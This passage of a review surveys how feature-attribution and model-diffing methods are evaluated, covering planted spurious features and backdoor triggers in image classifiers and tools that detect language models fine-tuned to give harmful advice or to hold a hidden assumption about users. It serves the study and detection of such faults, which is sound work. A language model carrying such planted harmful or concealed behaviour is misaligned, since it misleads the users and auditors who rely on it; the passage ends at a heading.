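The last two are not feature attributions, but some of the studies below compare them with attributions.

### Birds on sky, dogs on bamboo

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) sorted bugs into faults in the training data, faults in the model and faults in the input at test time. They tested 15 attribution methods, of which only LIME and Kernel SHAP are model-agnostic.

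Their first data bug was a spurious background. They put every bird in the training set against a sky and every dog in a bamboo forest, then trained a network to tell birds from dogs. When they showed it skies and bamboo forests without animals, it assigned 97% of them to the matching class, so it had clearly learned to rely on the background.

A correct attribution should then give all the importance to the background. The researchers compared each method's output with a mask that marked only the background, using the structural similarity index (SSIM), which is 1 for identical images and usually close to 0 for unrelated ones. LIME scored 0.59 and Kernel SHAP 0.58. Eleven of the other methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70, but two variants of SmoothGrad scored below 0.08.

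With a second mask, all 15 methods scored between 0.78 and 0.98. These scores are weaker evidence because the researchers weighted the mask by the attribution for the background alone. The highest score came from one of the two methods that had failed on the first mask.

Adebayo and colleagues concluded that the methods can identify a spurious background. However, they didn't report the same scores for a network without this fault, and a method that highlighted backgrounds regardless of what the model had learned would also have scored well.

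The methods did worse on the other bugs:

- **Wrong labels.** The researchers flipped 10% of the training labels. The attributions for a mislabelled image looked much the same as those from a network trained with the correct label (SSIM of 0.73 to 0.99), so they would not help to find the mislabelled images.
- **Lost training.** They replaced a network's trained values with random ones, starting from the last layer. Guided backpropagation and several similar methods gave almost the same picture even when the later layers were random.
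- **Unfamiliar inputs.** They gave pictures of clothing to networks trained on other kinds of image. The attributions often looked like those from a network trained on clothing, although the two ranked the pixels very differently. A user who judges by eye could therefore miss the problem.

The researchers then asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells dog-breed classifiers. Participants saw images, predictions and attributions, and rated from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely") whether they would recommend the model for sale. These are the median ratings for three of the models.

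| Model | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Relies on the background | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Trained on wrong labels | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Participants clearly rejected the mislabelled model and the models with lost training or unfamiliar inputs, but mainly because they could see that the predictions were wrong. Opinions on the model that relied on the background varied more, and some people still recommended it. With Integrated Gradients, its median rating was the same as the sound model's. The study didn't show participants any LIME or Kernel SHAP explanations.

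### When users don't know what to look for

Another weakness of the birds and dogs test is that the researchers already knew which feature was spurious. In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) asked whether explanations help a user who doesn't know this. They planted a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background in X-rays of hands and knees and in photographs of dogs, matching each feature to one class.

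To check whether each model had learned the fault, they also added the feature to images that the model had put in other classes and counted how often it switched to the class that went with the feature. A faulty model had to switch more than 85% of the time, and a sound one less than 10%.

They then defined three measures, each based on the similarity of two explanations:

- **Known spurious signal detection** compares the faulty model's explanation of an image containing the feature with the correct explanation. A high score is good.
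- **Cause for concern** compares the faulty and sound models' explanations of images *without* the feature. A high score is bad, because a user who has only ordinary images would see nothing unusual.
- **False alarm** compares the two models' explanations of images *with* the feature. A high score is bad, because the sound model would look faulty too.

These are the scores for the hospital tag on hand X-rays.

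| Measure | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known signal | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Cause for concern | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| False alarm | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |

Guided backpropagation was the best at finding a known tag but also the most prone to false alarms. On the dog photographs, false alarms were even worse. With the gradient method, explanations matched the mask for the tag better for the sound model (0.76) than for the faulty one (0.71). None of the attribution methods reliably revealed the blurred background.

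The cause-for-concern scores are harder to interpret. Adebayo and colleagues treat SSIM scores of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, so three of the methods produced different explanations for the faulty and sound models. But a user with only one model can't make that comparison, and explanations for two sound models with different random seeds might differ just as much.

The researchers tested TCAV and influence functions in a similar way. TCAV detected the tag and the stripes, but only when the user included them among the concepts to test. It missed the blur even when the user included it. TCAV was less prone to false alarms than the attributions. When the model was faulty, influence functions ranked more training images with the spurious feature near the top, but only if the user chose a test image that contained the feature.

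In a second user study, 200 people rated models from 1 to 5. The researchers told only some participants about possible spurious features. These are the median ratings.

| Explanation | Sound model, not told | Sound model, told | Faulty model, not told | Faulty model, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

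Participants who had not been told never clearly rejected the faulty model, whichever explanation they saw. Among those who had been told, only the TCAV group did. Still, the explanations lowered the faulty model's median rating from 4 to 3 among people who had not been told. Influence functions also lowered the sound model's rating, so they may have just made people generally more cautious. Neither part of the study included LIME or SHAP, so the results don't show how well those methods work.

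### Information that people can't see

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that the three measures are hard to interpret and can't compare different types of explanation. They proposed replacing the user with a classifier. For each spurious feature, they trained 100 faulty and 100 sound models on images of simple shapes. They then trained the classifier on explanations from 70 models of each kind to identify which came from faulty models. The Explainer Divergence Score is the classifier's accuracy on explanations from the remaining 60 models, where 0.5 is no better than chance.

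To check the score itself, Cardozo and colleagues made artificial explanations whose quality they knew. Their "ideal" heat maps marked a spurious stripe for the faulty model and the shape for the sound model. They then added noise to these maps or replaced them with noise.

| Invented heat map | Explainer Divergence Score | Known-signal score |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 0.823 | 1.000 |
| Noisy | 0.702 | 0.970 |
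| Pure noise | 0.512 | 0.965 |

This test is useful because it plants a fault in the explanation instead of the model. The known-signal score barely separates an ideal explanation from noise here. But that may be specific to this setup, since Adebayo and colleagues measured an SSIM below 0.00023 between random images of the size they used. Anyone who uses SSIM should measure the score that noise gets on their own data.

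With real explanations, the classifier did better than guessing for every method and spurious feature. Integrated Gradients scored between 0.72 and 0.83 on one set of shapes and at least 0.98 on the other. On the second set, the score was just as high for images that neither contained the feature nor belonged to the affected class, even though people could see nothing suspicious in those heat maps.

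The two studies are compatible. Adebayo and colleagues showed that people often don't recognise an unfamiliar fault from explanations, while Cardozo and colleagues showed that the explanations still contain information about it. However, Cardozo and colleagues trained their classifier on 140 models with known labels, and the faulty ones all had the same spurious feature as the models in the test. A user with one suspicious model has no such training set. A harder test would be to train the classifier on models with a spurious square and try it on models with a spurious stripe.

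### Watching a model learn a fault

When the correct attribution is unknown, a common way to score an attribution is to delete the features it marks as important and measure how far the model's confidence falls. *Good-looking but Lacking Faithfulness* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2023) found that deleting random features often lowered confidence more, and proposed three tests that check for matching trends instead.

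Two of the tests use a backdoor, such as a small white square that makes an image classifier give a chosen answer. In one, the researchers save copies of the model while it learns the backdoor. As the square gains influence over the answer, the attribution method should mark more of it as important. In the other, they show the finished model a growing part of the square. The third test uses no backdoor and checks whether attributions change most when the model's training error changes most. Each test's score is the correlation, from −1 to 1, between the two trends it compares.

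He and colleagues tested LIME, Kernel SHAP, occlusion and seven methods that need access to a model's internals. The seven include DeepLIFT, which they class as black-box although it uses the network's layers. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, occlusion averaged 0.71 over the three tests, level with the best gradient-based method. LIME and Kernel SHAP were the worst on larger photographs. LIME improved with more altered copies of each image, but gained little beyond about 500.

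The same method can score very differently on different tests. In the examples that He and colleagues plot, the gradient method scores 0.979 as the model learns the backdoor and −0.880 as the square grows. A correlation also does not measure the size of the change, so a method that marked 1% of the square at first and 5% at the end could still score close to 1.

He and colleagues checked their results with a fault like the one in the birds and dogs study, using aeroplanes on coasts and cats in bedrooms. A variant of Integrated Gradients that adds noise and squares the gradients matched the background mask well (SSIM of 0.81), while the ordinary version, which marked both the aeroplane and the sky, scored only 0.25. But the mask is a correct answer only if the model relies on nothing but the background, and when the researchers swapped the backgrounds, the model's predictions followed them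 only about 65% of the time. The model evidently used the objects too, so the method that marked both may have been more faithful.

### Watermarks and code words in 2026

Newer work has strengthened the finding about false alarms. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) added a translucent watermark to photographs of cats and dogs. For one group of models, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats in the training data had the watermark. For a second group, half of each did, so the watermark didn't help distinguish cats from dogs. A third group was trained on photographs without it. The first group's AUC fell from 0.92 to 0.79 on test data where the watermark was equally common on cats and dogs, which shows that these models relied on it.

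All five attribution methods gave the watermarked area about twice the average importance, whichever group the model came from. Whether the watermark had been a useful or irrelevant cue in training explained only 2% to 3% of the variation in importance, so a user who saw it highlighted would learn almost nothing about whether the model depended on it. An edge-detection filter, which doesn't use the model, also highlighted the watermark. Clark and colleagues conclude that the methods mostly respond to bright or sharply outlined parts of an image.

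Some of that importance may still be faithful to the model. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) defines the correct explanation as the features that influence the model's prediction, whether or not the model has learned the right relationship. By that standard, a watermark can be part of the correct explanation even for a model trained without watermarks, and the third group did perform slightly worse when watermarks appeared. All five methods, including Gradient SHAP, need the network's internals, so the experiment should be repeated with LIME, Kernel SHAP and occlusion, which don't.

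*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) applies SHAP to features inside a language model and checks it against known edits. SHAP identified inserted features fairly well (AUC 0.79) but removed ones hardly better than chance (0.52). This test isn't model-agnostic either, but it suggests that validators should plant both insertions and removals.

In *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?*, Delaunay (2026) tested model-agnostic methods on language models that return probabilities for a fixed list of answers instead of writing text. He planted rules in the prompt to treat a routine medical note as an emergency if it contained code words such as "velvet" or "cobalt". Some rules required one word, some either of two, and some both. Other notes contained only a near miss, as a negative control. Planting faults this way requires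 no retraining, but a model may handle an instruction differently from a behavior it learned in training.

Rules with "either" and "both" are the case in which Shapley values are identical. To separate them, Delaunay also calculated interactions between words. For a model with two features, the interaction is

f({1, 2}) − f({1}) − f({2}) + f(∅),

which is −1 if either word is enough and 1 if the model needs both.

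An interaction can be hard to see when probabilities are close to 1. In Delaunay's example, removing one of two redundant cues lowers the probability only from 0.989 to 0.943, but lowers its log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), from 4.5 to 2.8. Using log-odds made "either" rules easier to recover when probabilities were close to 1, but made "both" rules harder to recover and brought no consistent benefit on ordinary text. Since a user rarely knows in advance which kind of rule a model follows, these results are a reason to calculate both the probability and log-odds versions, which use the same model outputs.

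## Scoring explanations when the correct one is unknown

Researchers who plant a fault in a model know roughly what a correct explanation should look like. The user of an ordinary model doesn't, so the usual test is instead to change the input and check whether the output changes as the explanation predicts. If an attribution gives most of the weight to a white line on the road, removing the line should change the output a lot, and removing a tree should change it very little.

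### Infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness

*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) compares three established scores. In all of them, s(x) is the model's output for input x, such as the probability it assigns to "stop sign".

Infidelity applies to attributions. If φ is the list of attributions and I is a change subtracted from the input, then

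infidelity(φ) = average of (φ·I − [s(x) − s(x − I)])²

over many changes I. When the changes simply remove features, φ·I is the sum of the removed features' attributions. Infidelity is then the mean squared error of the attribution's predictions, and lower is better.

Detector A from the previous section output 0.90 with both the sign and the line present. Removing the sign lowers the output by 0.30, and removing the line lowers it by 0.60. The Shapley values were 0.25 and 0.55, so each is off by 0.05, and infidelity over these two changes is 0.0025. An attribution of 0.30 and 0.60 would have an infidelity of zero, the best possible score. But if the user also tries removing both features together, the output falls by 0.80. The Shapley values add up to 0.80, while the other attribution adds up to 0.90. Over all three changes, infidelity is 0.0017 for the Shapley values and 0.0033 for the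 other attribution, so the Shapley values now score better.

Infidelity also depends on the scale of the output, so a score such as 0.0025 means little without a baseline. One simple baseline is to attribute zero to every feature, which would score 0.225 on the first two changes.

The other two scores apply to a set of features R that an explanation names as the important ones:

sufficiency(R) = s(x) − s(x with only R)

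comprehensiveness(R) = s(x) − s(x without R).

A low sufficiency score is good because it means the named features alone keep the output high. A high comprehensiveness score is good because it means the output falls without them.

### Two true explanations in opposite order

Suppose a model outputs 0.9 if features a and b are both present, or if c and d are both present, and 0.2 otherwise. All four are present in the input, so the output is 0.9.

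| Explanation | Output with only these | Output without these | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {a, b} | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 (best) | 0 (worst) |
| {a, c} | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

The explanation {a, b} scores better on sufficiency, while {a, c} scores better on comprehensiveness, and both scores are correct. Features a and b are enough to produce the high output, but removing them does not lower it because the model still has c and d. Removing a and c lowers the output because it breaks both pairs, although a and c are not enough to produce it by themselves.

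Infidelity doesn't solve this problem. If the user removes one feature at a time, the output never changes, so the attribution with the best infidelity score is zero for every feature. The Shapley values are 0.175 for each of the four features, which correctly treats them alike but doesn't show that they work in pairs.

Shanklin and colleagues prove that all three scores can disagree at once. Their model also has four features and outputs 20 when given all of them. They compare three attributions, calculating sufficiency and comprehensiveness from the two highest-ranked features of each.

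| Top two features | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each attribution wins on one score. The model isn't especially strange, since adding a feature never lowers its output.

### Three choices inside every score

Shanklin and colleagues rewrite eight published scores in a common form to show where they differ. Each score has a set of comparisons (the altered inputs to test), a way to rate the model's response to each one, and a way to combine the ratings. Infidelity uses random changes and averages the squared errors. Comprehensiveness uses a single change and measures the fall in output. Another score removes image regions one after another, starting with the highest-ranked, and averages the falls in output. It rates each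 response the same way as comprehensiveness, so the two scores differ only in their comparisons.

Shanklin and colleagues argue that each score measures exactly what its formula defines, so better measurement would do little to make the scores agree. The problem is that an explanation such as {a, b} doesn't specify whether the features are enough for the output or necessary for it. Someone has to decide what the explanation claims before anyone can check its accuracy, and the reasons for that decision have to come from the setting in which people will use the explanation.

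The four-feature example supports this argument, because more data would not make its two scores converge. But a developer could abuse this argument by calculating several scores and then finding reasons for the most flattering one. Developers should therefore choose a score before seeing the results, as with the versions of McNemar's test.

### The reasons on a credit denial notice

When a US lender turns down an application, it must state the "principal reasons". Researchers at Wells Fargo proposed choosing these reasons with a form of Shapley value. They compare the applicant with a reference profile that the lender would approve, split the gap between their scores among factors such as credit history, and name the factors with the largest shares. Shanklin and colleagues show that this is equivalent to choosing the notice that does best on a particular measure of faithfulness, and ask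 whether that measure is justified in this setting.

They first consider the reference profile. The notice has to explain why the lender denied the application instead of approving it, and it should help the applicant qualify next time. Both are reasons to compare her with someone who only just qualified. The procedure allows this, but the bank's researchers illustrated the procedure with a profile at the favourable 75th percentile on every measure. The official guidance does not clearly favour this comparison, since one of its example methods uses applicants at or slightly above the passing score and another uses all applicants.

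The Shapley method is harder to justify when factors act together. In an example from Shanklin and colleagues, a short credit history and high use of available credit add 4 to the log-odds of default, but only in combination. Missed payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5, each independently. The Shapley method splits the 4 equally, 2 for each factor, so a notice listing the top two reasons names missed payments and inquiries. Yet correcting the credit-use figure alone would remove the full 4. If that figure were a clerical error, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

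Sufficiency and comprehensiveness disagree here too.

| Factors named | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Missed payments, inquiries | 4 | 5.5 |
| Missed payments, credit use | 6.5 | 7 |

Comprehensiveness seems closer to what an applicant needs, since it measures how much her score would improve if she corrected the named factors. But ranking factors by their individual effects doesn't always work. If either of two factors is enough to trigger a penalty, correcting only one leaves the penalty in place, so neither gets any credit. Shanklin and colleagues identify the decision but leave it open, so the lender must make and defend it.

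### Inputs that could never occur

All these scores require the user to remove features, and the resulting inputs may be unlike anything in the training data. For example, covering the line in a photograph of a road with grey squares doesn't produce a realistic photograph of a road without a line. In a table, replacing one column at a time can produce a record of a 25-year-old with 40 years of work experience. The model's output may then fall because the input is strange rather than because the removed feature was important. More generally, an explanation can be misleading if the model behaves differently on such inputs than on realistic ones.

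*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) describes a remedy called ROAR, for "remove and retrain". Researchers delete the highest-ranked features from the data, train a new model on what remains, and compare its accuracy with that of a model trained after random deletions. The new model is trained on data with deleted features, so test inputs with the same deletions resemble its training data. But each test requires retraining, which a user of a closed model can't do, and the result applies to the new model rather than the original. In the four-feature example, a model trained without a and b could rely on c and d.

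Retraining can also introduce a new clue. *How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* (2026) notes that the shape of the deleted area can reveal the class. For example, a bird-shaped hole still suggests a bird. A later method, ROAD, therefore fills the gap with estimated values and skips the retraining. Other researchers fill gaps with a generative model, but then they have to validate that model too.

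Keeping inputs realistic can change what an attribution means. Suppose two columns always have the same value, and the model uses only the first, which raises its output by 0.8. If SHAP replaces the columns independently, the first gets 0.8 and the second gets 0, but SHAP has to run the model on unrealistic rows in which the columns differ. If SHAP allows only realistic rows, knowing either column reveals the other, so each gets 0.4. The independent version describes the model's formula better, because the realistic version gives credit to a column that the model ignores. A report of SHAP values should specify which version it used.

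### Two tests from 2026

In *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data*, Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues (May 2026) compared LIME, Kernel SHAP and feature ablation, which replaces one feature at a time with its average and records the change in output. They used 32 datasets and three types of model: logistic regression, random forests and boosted trees. From each dataset they selected, where possible, five instances per class that all three models got right and five that all three got wrong.

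The results were grouped by model performance, and scores were averaged within each group. "Faithfulness estimate" measures, on a scale from −1 to 1, how well attributions match the changes in output when features are altered. "Selectivity" measures how the output changes as features are removed in order of importance, and lower values are better. "Average sensitivity" measures how much an explanation changes when the input changes slightly, and lower values mean more stability.

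| Method | Faithfulness estimate | Average sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Feature ablation | 0.79 to 0.99 | 0.02 to 0.64 |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.21 to 0.57 | 0.89 to 1.46 |
| LIME | −0.10 to 0.50 | 0.12 to 0.45 |

Feature ablation looks far more faithful, but Pereira and colleagues point out that the faithfulness score works in much the same way as ablation. The score therefore largely checks ablation against itself. The three methods' average selectivity scores differed by at most about 0.04 within any group. The methods may be equally good, or selectivity may barely distinguish good rankings from bad ones. Including a random ranking would have helped show which.

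Stability alone doesn't show that an explanation is informative, since one that gave every input the same numbers would be perfectly stable. Kernel SHAP's instability may partly be sampling noise, because the researchers used only 200 altered copies per instance and the datasets had 93 features on average. Running the method twice on the same unchanged input would show how much of the variation is noise.

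Another common check is whether several attribution methods agree. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, from October, gives reason to distrust this check. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder to extract features from inside the language model GPT-2 Small, and trained a small neural network to predict the sentiment of film reviews from 116 of them. They ranked these features by importance using SHAP and two gradient-based methods. Then they altered each feature inside GPT-2 and measured how much the model's preference for "wonderful" over "awful" changed.

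The three methods' rankings correlated with each other at 0.42 to 0.80, but with the size of the measured effects at only 0.20 to 0.28. None significantly predicted the direction of the effects. Part of the gap may come from the design, since the attributions explained the small network while the measurements were of GPT-2, and an attribution could be faithful to one and not the other. Even so, methods that share assumptions can agree for reasons unrelated to the model under study.

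The study also found that including inactive features can make an explanation method look better than it is. In the small network, many features were inactive in any given sentence, and removing an inactive feature does nothing. With these features included, SHAP values calculated for each sentence appeared to predict the size of effects much better than SHAP values averaged over many sentences (0.35 against −0.22). Among active features only, the averaged values did better (0.37 against 0.08). Validators of input-output tools could make a similar mistake by including words or columns that are absent from the instance.

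### What a report should state

Sarpong and Commey propose that anyone who publishes attributions should report ten things:

1. the model, its training data and the exact output explained
2. what counts as a feature, and any processing before display
3. the baseline or reference data
4. how the method represents a missing feature
5. how it samples sets of features, or the path it follows from the baseline
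6. which mathematical properties it satisfies
7. the number of samples, the random seeds and the approximation error
8. whether attributions change when the model's weights or training labels are randomised
9. at least one faithfulness score and one stability score
10. known weaknesses that apply in this setting

Most of these items take a line each. Users of a closed model can't complete the eighth, because they can't randomise the model's weights or retrain it. The ninth is too lenient given the disagreements above, because it lets authors choose whichever faithfulness score favours them. They should also explain why that score fits the intended use and report its value for a random explanation.

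### What attributions cannot reveal

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that SHAP and similar methods, even when computed exactly, can be no better than random guessing at predicting what happens when a feature changes.

Suppose two loan models use only income. Both give an approval probability of 0.2 at the baseline income of $20,000 and 0.9 at the applicant's income of $50,000. In one model the probability keeps rising with income, while in the other it peaks at $45,000 and then falls. SHAP attributions must add up to the difference between the applicant's probability and the baseline probability, so income gets 0.7 in both models. The applicant can't tell from this number whether earning slightly more would help her.

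The theorem covers any attribution method that is complete and linear. Complete means that the attributions add up to the difference from the baseline, as SHAP's do. Linear means that if a model just adds up separate functions of each feature, each attribution depends only on that feature's own function. The proof also needs two assumptions about the setting:

- The feature is continuous, and the baseline includes values outside the range of changes that the user is asking about.
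- The possible models are varied enough to combine the behaviours in question near the input with simple, piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size usually are.

Under these conditions, take any two behaviours near the input, such as rising and falling, and any rule for telling them apart from the attribution alone. Then

sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1,

where the two terms are the rule's worst-case chances of recognising each behaviour. Tossing a coin achieves 1. The proof generalises the loan example: it adjusts two models far from the input until their attributions match.

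This is a worst-case result, and the methods might do better on trained models. Bilodeau and colleagues tested neural networks on eight real datasets and found that SHAP and Integrated Gradients still performed close to random guessing. LIME and plain gradients, which the theorem doesn't cover, could do better on simple tabular data. On images, every method was close to random guessing, but the test treated single pixels as features, while LIME normally uses patches.

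The researchers recommend testing the model directly. For example, a user can check whether a higher income would help by raising the income in the input and running the model again. This works well for one specific question, but the number of queries grows quickly as more features are combined, and the altered inputs still have to be realistic.

Knowing that a model is simple also helps. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, call an explanation informative if it narrows down how the model could behave on other inputs more than the prediction alone does. They prove that exact SHAP values are uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth but informative for shallow enough trees. Users of a closed model rarely know whether it is simple enough for its explanations to be informative.

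A different limit applies to explanations of a training recipe rather than one finished model. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) considers rankings of features by their overall importance. If two features are strongly correlated, models retrained with the same recipe may rank them in opposite orders. Any single ranking that puts one feature above the other will then contradict at least one of the models. In the paper's survey of 77 public datasets, 68% had unstable rankings. Averaging the importance over at least 25 retrained models made reversals rare, but for two interchangeable features the correct result is a tie.

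## Describing in words how two language models differ

Model diffing tools write sentences describing how two language models differ, such as "the new model gives shorter answers", and test those descriptions. A company could use these tools to compare its new chatbot with its old one. Both chatbots will write several paragraphs when asked for travel advice, and the important differences may be in tone, caution or honesty. Feature attributions are not much use for this comparison because they explain one prediction at a time, and neither is McNemar's test, because it requires answers that are right or wrong.

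The term "model diffing" originally meant comparing two models' internal representations, and *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) still uses it that way. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) also compares the models' internals, and describes the differences in words. The tools below need only the models' outputs, so most of them can compare closed models from different companies.

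### From comparing texts to comparing models

*Describing Differences between Text Distributions with Natural Language* (Zhong, Snell and colleagues, 2022) introduced the basic method, which describes how any two collections of text differ. A language model called the proposer reads five texts from each collection and suggests a description, such as "is more positive". A second model, the verifier, then checks each description on 400 random pairs of texts, because ten texts can easily differ by chance. It judges every pair in both orders so that any preference for the first or second text cancels out.

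The researchers tried this on 54 pairs of collections that people had already described. The tool succeeded if any of its top five descriptions meant the same or nearly the same as a human one. A version of GPT-3 succeeded on 7% of the tasks by itself and on 31% with the verifier. Training the proposer for the job raised this to 61%, and a larger proposer reached 76%.

On another seven tasks, the best system's closest description was correlated with the right answer but had a different meaning. Zhong and colleagues give the example of "people need shelter" for texts about an earthquake. The verifier can't reject such a description, because it fits one collection better than the other.

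*VibeCheck* (Dunlap, Mandal and colleagues, 2024) applied the idea to pairs of language models. GPT-4o reads small batches of prompts with both models' answers and proposes "vibes", which are scales such as "formal to friendly". Two other language models then judge which answer is further along each scale. A verdict counts as 1 for one model, −1 for the other and 0 for a tie. A verdict that changes when the answers swap places also counts as a tie. The average verdict is the separability score. VibeCheck drops scales on which the judges rarely agree or the models barely differ, then looks for new scales among the answers it still can't tell apart.

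In one test, a simple classifier used the verdicts on ten VibeCheck scales to identify which answer came from Llama-3-70B and which from GPT-4 or Claude 3 Opus. It was right 80% of the time on held-out prompts, compared with 72% when it used a ready-made list of ten common scales. With the scales from only one round of proposals, it was right 69% of the time, so VibeCheck needed the later rounds to beat the ready-made list.

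Dunlap and colleagues also compared VibeCheck's findings with those of 200 people who had studied how ChatGPT's answers differ from human ones. VibeCheck found most of the same differences, but missed that ChatGPT may make up facts and takes questions too literally. The researchers attribute these misses to the proposer, GPT-4o, because GPT models in general have these weaknesses. GPT-4o can't report that another model invents facts if it can't recognise that they are invented.

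### Frequency and accuracy

Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*, compared two ways of generating such statements. Their LLM-based method builds on VibeCheck:

1. Both models answer 1,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots.
2. For each prompt, Gemini 2.5 Flash lists the differences between the two answers.
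3. A program replaces the models' names with a placeholder and groups differences with similar meanings. "A is wordier" and "B is wordier" therefore end up in the same group.
4. Gemini summarises each group as one statement about whichever model most of the differences point to. The researchers drop a group if fewer than 65% of its differences point to the same model.
5. An LLM judge, again Gemini 2.5 Flash, checks each statement on the original answers and then on answers to 500 held-out prompts.

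The judge receives the two answers in random order and is not told which model the statement is about. However, the same model proposes, summarises and judges, so its blind spots affect every stage.

The other method gives both models' answers to a third language model, Llama 3.3 70B. A sparse autoencoder breaks Llama's internal activity down into thousands of features, each of which tends to respond to one kind of content. The method finds the features that are active much more often for one model's answers than for the other's, and Gemini turns them into statements. The method needs only the answers of the two models it compares, so it also works on closed models.

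For each statement h and each held-out pair of answers, the judge's verdict J is 1 if it picks the model that the statement names, −1 if it picks the other model, and 0 if it picks neither. With n pairs,

frequency(h) = (number of pairs where J ≠ 0) / n

accuracy(h) = (number of pairs where J = 1) / (number of pairs where J ≠ 0).

Some earlier work used a single score, the share of pairs where J is 1 minus the share where it is −1. This is the same as VibeCheck's separability score, and it equals

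frequency × (2 × accuracy − 1).

Kempf and colleagues show that multiplying how often a behaviour appears by how consistently it is attributed to the named model can mislead, because very different behaviours can get the same score. A behaviour that appears in 10% of pairs and always comes from the named model scores 0.1 × 1 = 0.1. A behaviour that the judge sees in every pair, but attributes to the named model only 55% of the time, also scores 1 × (0.55 − 0.45) = 0.1.

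The evidence is also much stronger for the statement about the rare behaviour. On 500 pairs, the rare behaviour gives a split of 50 to 0 and the common one a split of 275 to 225. By McNemar's test, the second split has a p-value of about 0.025, which wouldn't be significant after correcting for 40 statements, whereas the first split would remain significant after almost any correction.

### Risky advice, a hidden assumption and a new Gemini

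The first test used a version of the language model Qwen-2.5-7B that researchers had trained on risky financial advice. Such training can make a model give harmful advice on other subjects too. These are some of the statements about the retrained model, with their scores on the held-out prompts. Three language models rated, from 1 to 5, how interesting each statement would be if true.

| Method | Statement about the retrained model | Accuracy | Frequency | Interest |
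|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM-based | Gives unethical, dangerous or harmful advice | 100% | 3.4% | 2.7 |
| LLM-based | Gives much shorter answers | 94% | 83% | 1.7 |
| LLM-based | Often makes up facts | 71% | 39% | 3.3 |
| Autoencoder | Gives potentially harmful advice, often as an oversimplified or overconfident solution | 97% | 17% | 4.3 |
| Autoencoder | Uses more connecting words in sentences that encourage harmful actions | 91% | 9% | 4.3 |

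Both methods found the planted behaviour. A frequency of 3.4% is only 17 of the 500 pairs, but the judge picked the retrained model in all 17. A judge that was guessing would pick the same model all 17 times only about once in 65,000 tries, so the finding is solid. The frequency is low because most WildChat prompts give the model no opportunity to offer harmful advice.

Only the LLM-based method reported that the retrained model gave shorter answers than the original. A direct count confirmed this, with answers averaging 68 tokens (words or pieces of words) for the retrained model and 496 for the original.

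The interest ratings are less useful, because a safety team that read only the statements rated most interesting could miss the plainest description of the harmful advice. That description got 2.7, while the statement about connecting words got 4.3.

For the second test, the researchers used a version of Gemma-2-9b trained to assume, without saying so, that the user is a woman. Neither method found this assumption. Both correctly reported that the retrained model gave shorter answers and sometimes repeated itself, but these changes were only side effects of the training.

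The researchers then confirmed that the training had worked, since the model did assume a female user when asked questions such as "What should I wear to a wedding?" But another language model judged only 57 of the 1,000 WildChat prompts likely to elicit this assumption. The researchers collected 200 answers per model to each of these prompts, and fewer than 7% assumed a female user. The original model's rate was, if anything, slightly higher. A larger set of 513 suitable prompts also showed no clear difference between the models.

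This still counts as a miss, but the behaviour was almost absent from the answers, so better clustering or a better judge would hardly have helped. Kempf and colleagues suggest choosing prompts that target a suspected behaviour, but that doesn't help find behaviours nobody suspects, which is the main reason to use model diffing.

The third test compared the stable version of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with a preview from September 2025, with no planted differences. The LLM-based method reported that the preview used more tables, with 96.5% accuracy at 11.4% frequency. The autoencoder method reported more "pipe and hyphen characters", which form tables in plain text. A program that searched for tables found them in 0.7% of the stable version's answers and 13.9% of the preview's. Equations rose from 5.2% to 11.1%.

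These counts are the best evidence in the study for any of the statements about Gemini, because they don't depend on a judge. But few behaviours are as easy to count as tables. Across all the statements about Gemini, the LLM-based method was only 63% accurate and the autoencoder method 72%, whereas both were more than 87% accurate on each of the retrained models. The Gemini comparison, between two versions of one product, is probably closer to what most users want than a comparison between a model and its deliberately damaged copy.

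Overall, the two methods had similar accuracy and frequency. The LLM-based statements more often described behaviour, while the autoencoder's more often described particular words and symbols.

### Thirty-six planted personas

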